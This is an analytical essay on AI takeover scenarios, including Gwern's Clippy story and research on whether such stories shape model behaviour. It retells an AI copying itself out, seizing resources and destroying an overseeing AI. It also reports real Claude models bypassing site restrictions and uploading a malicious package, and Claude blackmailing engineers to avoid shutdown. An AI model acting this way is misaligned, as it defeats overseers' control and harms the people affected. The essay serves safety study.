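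The title *AI 2027* was never a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten subtitled its announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo said his earlier success should increase people's trust in the new scenario by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He agreed with Collier that each added layer of speculation makes a scenario less likely, and *AI 2027* has to get more technological transitions right than its predecessor did.

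### Gwern's takeover, from one second to one week

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, describes a fast takeoff and a catastrophe that unfolds over a few weeks. The story uses only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about, such as how larger models trained on more data tend to gain new abilities. Gwern wanted to stretch readers' imagination and make the machine learning of 2022 look strange to them again. The story's headings mark the time since a training run began.

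**1 Second.** A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook reruns an experiment because a reviewer asked for error bars. The system, HQU, begins as random programs, and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that earn the most reward in simulated games. The run is too small to trigger the reporting rules that governments adopted after an earlier accident.

**1 Minute.** The researcher goes out to bars in San Francisco. The run has live internet access because the company wants agents that can use real websites, and this access hasn't caused any serious harm so far.

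At the one-hour mark, HQU learns that controlling its surroundings is a good general way to solve problems. A small, lucky improvement in its design begins to compound.

**1 Day.** At three in the morning, HQU's abilities jump, and it begins to model itself as an agent in a world. It understands that its reward comes from software that could be changed. Then it reads an old web page about "Clippy", an imaginary AI that behaves well until it can seize power and make paperclips. Clippy's situation resembles its own, so HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy.

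That tiny probability matters because HQU imagines Clippy taking over the world and setting its own reward as high as it likes. Even a 0.001% chance of such a reward outweighs everything else HQU could gain. Its choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do, and it counts the shift as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1%, and its log-odds rise by one unit an hour. If these are natural logarithms, HQU would reach even odds in about seven hours. Before then, it copies itself to a computer outside the company.

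**1 Week.** Now calling itself Clippy, the system steals money, rents computing power and spreads to about a billion devices. It turns people against one another online and discredits the researchers who might understand what is happening. A cautious government AI, built from many weak parts whose messages people can read, tells its overseers to shut everything down. They run it again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys it meanwhile. On Thursday, governments and companies cut off much of the internet, but Clippy2, a far more capable successor, has just finished training. It plans to use nanomachines against people, and humanity loses within weeks.

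HQU differs from the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's Part II, which behave well for years. It seeks power to secure reward, and the speed of its takeover is partly its own choice. Clippy calculates that hiding for years or decades would give it better odds if nobody had noticed its escape, but it can't rule out that someone has, so it moves at once. A system with better information about its makers might have waited, which would have brought the story closer to Christiano's.

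The passage about Clippy's web page is the most original step in the story and also one of the weakest. It requires a system that values a reward far beyond anything in its training and acts on a one-in-100,000 chance of getting it. A system whose reward estimates stayed within the range it had experienced would have no such reason to act. The plot doesn't need this step, though, because HQU already knows that software sets its reward and that control solves problems, and those two beliefs could lead to the same decision. Whether writing about AI takeover affects the models trained on it is a separate, empirical question.

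### Does the technical detail hold together?

The original page of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is full of links to research papers, and readers disagreed about what the links prove. The story's opening describes an evolutionary search that produces programs, which learn while they play. In the comments on the story, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had read many of the papers, could not work out what kind of system HQU is. After rereading the opening sections several times, nostalgebraist still couldn't tell how many layers of learning there were, which layer did the searching, or what the programs took as input.

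The belief "I am Clippy" has to build up over many episodes, which requires one learner that carries its memory forward, but an evolutionary search tests many candidates and discards most of them. The story could combine the two, and in one sentence the system copies what it has learned into the next episode, but the story doesn't explain how the combination works. Each paper may support the ability Gwern cites it for without showing that one small training run could produce all of these abilities together.

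Some of the arithmetic is also loose. By the second Friday, Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest earlier AI run. Gwern concludes that it accounts for 90% of all the computing ever used for the largest runs. If record runs double in size each time, as he assumes, the earlier ones add up to only about twice the largest, and Clippy's share is closer to 99.8%. The error understates Clippy's share but doesn't affect the plot.

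Another commenter, Jiro, called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which someone piles up more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. Someone replied that the trick depends on many independent arguments for one conclusion, whereas Gwern was supporting successive steps of a single argument. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that Jiro could have made the charge useful by opening the first three references and reporting what was wrong with them.

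A commenter called LGS did examine one link. Gwern cites MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, as an example of a network that learns to search through possible moves internally. LGS objected that MuZero's designers built the search in by hand. Despite the earlier criticism, nostalgebraist partly defended Gwern, arguing that the network might learn to do some searching itself because it is trained to predict what the built-in search will choose. LGS replied that this possibility was not evidence, and offered to reconsider if the network could beat people at Go with the built-in search switched off.

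That exchange is typical of the problem. The link leads to relevant research that doesn't establish the sentence's claim, and a reader has to know the field well to notice. One commenter was impressed that the links showed the scenario to be feasible "in every single example", but they can't show that. A scenario with many well-sourced steps can still fail at an unsourced one. The weakest step in this story is the night on which a small system suddenly overtakes much larger ones, which Gwern explains largely by luck.

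### A real comparison from October 2026

AI systems have since done some of what HQU does in its first day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

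As in the story, developers had given a model live internet access during tests, and it reached real systems in ways they had not intended. The researchers in Gwern's story think live access is worth the risk because old copies of websites make poor practice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its own findings by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations.

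Claude's motives look different from those of HQU, which breaks out because it takes a piece of fiction to be about itself. Anthropic traced the more serious incidents, which it assessed in September, to two habits. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet rather than in an exercise, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library that programmers install software from.

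The October report supports Gwern's picture of a capable system that treats a restriction as one more obstacle, and of developers who find out afterwards. None of the four kinds of behaviour in the report involves a model copying itself elsewhere, gathering money or computing power, or trying to take control of its reward. The report also provides no evidence for the overnight leap in ability that makes his escaped program unstoppable.

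## Whether detailed stories inform people or mislead them

Each detail that Kokotajlo and Gwern added made their stories less likely to come true as written. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, a five-step story has about a 33% chance of coming true, and a ten-step story about 11%. A vaguer story is more likely to come true but gives critics less to check. For example, "AI will cause serious trouble" is quite likely to be true, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what to watch for.

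Christiano acknowledged in *What failure looks like* that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". But when Richard Ngo later went back to the post to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, he found them very vague and lowered his credence in the scenario. In one passage, a few automated systems "go off the rails" after a local shock. Ngo couldn't tell what those systems would be doing or which shocks people could recover from. He also couldn't tell whether AI would need to control the military or only basic infrastructure, or how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

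Ngo had apparently been crediting the post with examples it didn't contain, and without them he had less reason to think that a workable version existed, even though a vague claim covers more possible futures than a precise one. Rohin Shah agreed that the post was light on detail, but found even its abstract stories much more compelling than the usual ones, in which people ignore the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the post was about a future catastrophe or was "just a description of current events". It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a forecast that already fits the present.

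### One unlikely story among many

The 11% figure applies to one path, so it puts no ceiling on the chance of catastrophe. If the stories $s_1, s_2, \dots$ cover all the ways people could lose control, and no two can both happen, then

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = \sum_i P(s_i).$$

A hundred detailed stories with a 0.2% chance each add up to 20%. The Alignment Forum's short entry *Burdensome details* makes the same point, that the details a theory leaves open "can be summed over". Someone who predicts only that people will lose control doesn't have to say whether a war or a cyberattack will trigger it.

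Adding up the probabilities of different stories has a limit, though, because many of them share steps. Every variant of Christiano's Part II requires that training regularly produces influence-seeking systems and that people fail to weed them out. If there is a 10% chance that both conditions hold, the combined probability of all the variants can't exceed 10%, however many there are. A critic of Part II therefore does better to dispute those conditions than to argue about whether an army would ignore its orders.

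Some people think the details don't matter. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, recounts a popular analogy that people can be confident Magnus Carlsen will beat them at chess without knowing how. That confidence is justified because Carlsen has a long public record of winning under fixed rules. AI has no such record of defeating human institutions, so the analogy assumes the superiority that the argument needs to establish.

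### Why detail persuades

People often judge a story more likely when it has more details, though they should judge it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. People who commit it rate "A and B" as more probable than B alone, although $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, applied their work to predictions about the future in *Burdensome Details* (2007).

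In a 1981 experiment cited in the essay, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cut sounded like Reagan, and people judged the statement by how well it resembled him. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

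Nick Tarleton, a commenter on the essay, thought the second group might have had a good excuse. Each group saw only one statement, so the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a likely cause that the first had failed to imagine. This excuse doesn't apply to the Reagan experiment, where subjects compared the two statements directly. But a good AI scenario can likewise raise a reader's estimate by showing a route the reader hadn't considered. Readers may find it hard to tell whether a story has done this or merely felt real.

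Writing more scenarios doesn't necessarily make people less biased. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave too much probability to too many of them, so that the total could exceed 100%. For AI Impacts' vignettes to reduce bias, their writers should also give probabilities that add up to 100%, including a share for futures nobody has written about.

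Yudkowsky also objected to fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* because a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over several. He illustrated the difference with a parody of a story whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. He argued that readers then remember the chosen outcome as though it were a historical case. For example, they bring up the nuclear war that smart AI caused in *The Terminator* as if it had really happened on Alpha Centauri.

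Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional person's abilities. Readers can make the same mistake just as easily with the LessWrong stories. Clippy's escape is evidence of what Gwern found plausible in 2022, but it adds nothing to the research he cited.

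### The case for asking how

Another commenter on *Burdensome Details*, Richard, replied that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean that something like this will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would get little from a general warning. He admitted that some readers would mistake the details for the claim.

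Concrete stories can also suggest what to prevent. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* compares the causes of death in several of them, including bioweapons and drones in *AI 2027* and a lack of basic necessities in Critch's story. It argues that people should study these causes directly if they are the most likely ones. One commenter thought gradual disempowerment was harder to act on than extinction because its steps and ending were vaguer. This is a disadvantage of gradual stories. A government can guard a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, but it is much less clear what it should guard to prevent a slow loss of influence.

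Comparing stories can also expose assumptions they share. In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov argued in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that most well-known takeover stories assume fairly competent people, so the AI must be extraordinarily capable to win. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He thought Christiano and Critch had begun to explore incompetence without making it a subject in its own right.

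Kendiukhov drew on real blunders. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed it towards the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down, and the team was asleep during the run. A director of alignment at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. Kendiukhov wanted stories in which a government orders a laboratory to turn off its safety measures, or a company skips an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs.

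The vignette workshop's method may encourage the bias he noticed. When critics ask why the government doesn't step in, an author can answer by writing a more competent government and then a cleverer AI to defeat it. Critics are less likely to complain that everyone in the story is too sensible. But incompetence also changes the ending. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post thought that AI without superhuman abilities was much less likely to kill everyone, and might instead fill the internet with scams and broken code until people could no longer develop AI on a large scale.

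Kokotajlo challenged his critics to write an equally detailed scenario themselves, which started a separate argument on LessWrong. One member compared him to someone who redecorates a neglected common room while people who never helped complain about the result. Another replied that a person allergic to the new potted plants can object without redecorating. A third worried that the challenge would drive useful critics away.

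It is fair to ask critics for their own forecast if they object only that a scenario will turn out wrong somewhere, because every detailed scenario will. But this is an unfair demand to make of a critic who has found a particular fault. For example, the strength of titotal's objection to the timeline model behind *AI 2027* doesn't depend on whether titotal can predict 2027.

### What the public hears

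*What failure looks like* soon reached a wider audience through a Vox article by Dylan Matthews. Matthews wrote that humans become irrelevant rather than extinct in Christiano's first scenario. In his account of the second, society breaks down and the machines keep giving advice that some people follow. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control. Matthews had also taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake and thought his word choice had probably contributed to it, since he considered control of the military a central example of influence.

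Shulman and Christiano disagreed about how to fix this. Shulman wanted readers to understand that AI ends up controlling the means of force. Christiano worried that people who pictured a robot army defeating a united humanity would think unity was the solution, when he thought failure would probably come earlier and more easily. He also thought sensible people would react to "robots kill everyone" with disbelief. But he accepted that he had miscommunicated how the story ends, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. Matthews had filled in the vague ending with something milder than Christiano meant.

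Conversely, Wei Dai worried that readers would remember a vividly described risk as the main or only one. Dai listed five other possibilities, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane and space colonies that build terrible utopias. Christiano replied that he had described failure under fairly ordinary conditions so that readers could tell whether they doubted the risk itself or only aggravating factors such as war and fast takeoff.

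That helps in an argument with a sceptic, but policy has to deal with several scenarios at once. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario can make another worse, especially when the measure concentrates control over AI or distributes it widely. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies might prevent the careless experiment in Gwern's story, but could also create the small, enormously powerful group in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*.

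Tobias Baumann, who had questioned whether AI would make Christiano's problems worse, suggested dispensing with "tales of doom altogether". A forecaster could reasonably do that, but the public would still have stories from fiction. Yudkowsky wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Experiments could show which kind of story leaves people better informed, but no randomised study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gradual, sudden and unspecific warnings about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It randomly assigned Americans to read different articles and analysed 815 responses. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views, but a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic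 risks, which 97 participants read, had a substantial effect. The study measured views right after the reading, so the shift may not have lasted, and it did not test whether readers understood the risks better.

Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read different texts about safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts caused the increase. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. People chose to attend and all heard the same talk, so the survey can't be used to compare the effects of different kinds of stories. Kendiukhov thought stories about incompetence might be both more honest and more appealing to the public, but nobody seems to have tested this.

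### Do the stories teach AI to misbehave?

AI developers train language models on text from the internet, including stories about AI takeover. A model might learn from these stories how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data.

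The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained others on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. One situation came from a passage in *AI 2027* where an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between doing that and making the successor follow its developers' goals.

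The researchers tested the models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. These are the percentages of harmful choices on questions drawn from articles and other popular material about AI safety:

| What the model read | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
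| Added documents about badly behaved AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, only at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |

Before post-training, the bad examples made the models worse, especially when they came last. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, and the harm lasted only when the bad examples came late and in bulk. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Forum stories are probably closest to the case where bad examples appear throughout training, since they are scattered among the rest of a model's training data.

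Even the effects before post-training are weak evidence about the influence of stories like Gwern's. The researchers wrote thousands of documents to match each article question. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples spread throughout training made no difference. Their filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with material about evil robots, so the gap between the first two rows can't be attributed to takeover stories alone. Random guessing would produce 50% harmful choices, so the model trained on ordinary text showed little preference either way. The researchers also trained only one model per condition and tested it with multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than carrying out a takeover.

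Fiction in particular had a weak effect. Stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked far less well than documents about the dilemmas in the test. The researchers thought the stories might spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that such small models might be unable to apply the lessons to high-stakes situations.

Anthropic got better results from fiction with its larger Claude models. In tests, Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blamed gaps in its safety training. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits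 that explanation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Euronews reported this under the headline *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, which is a stronger claim than the research supports. Anthropic showed that good stories help, but it did not train a model without the bad ones to see whether the blackmail went away.

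Some people already withhold scenarios for this reason. A commenter on *On thinking about AI risks concretely* declined to describe any, partly to keep them out of the text that models learn from. But withholding scenarios prevents others from correcting them, and it may also be the less effective remedy. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples show an AI considering a harmful plan and rejecting it, so writing them required describing the plan.
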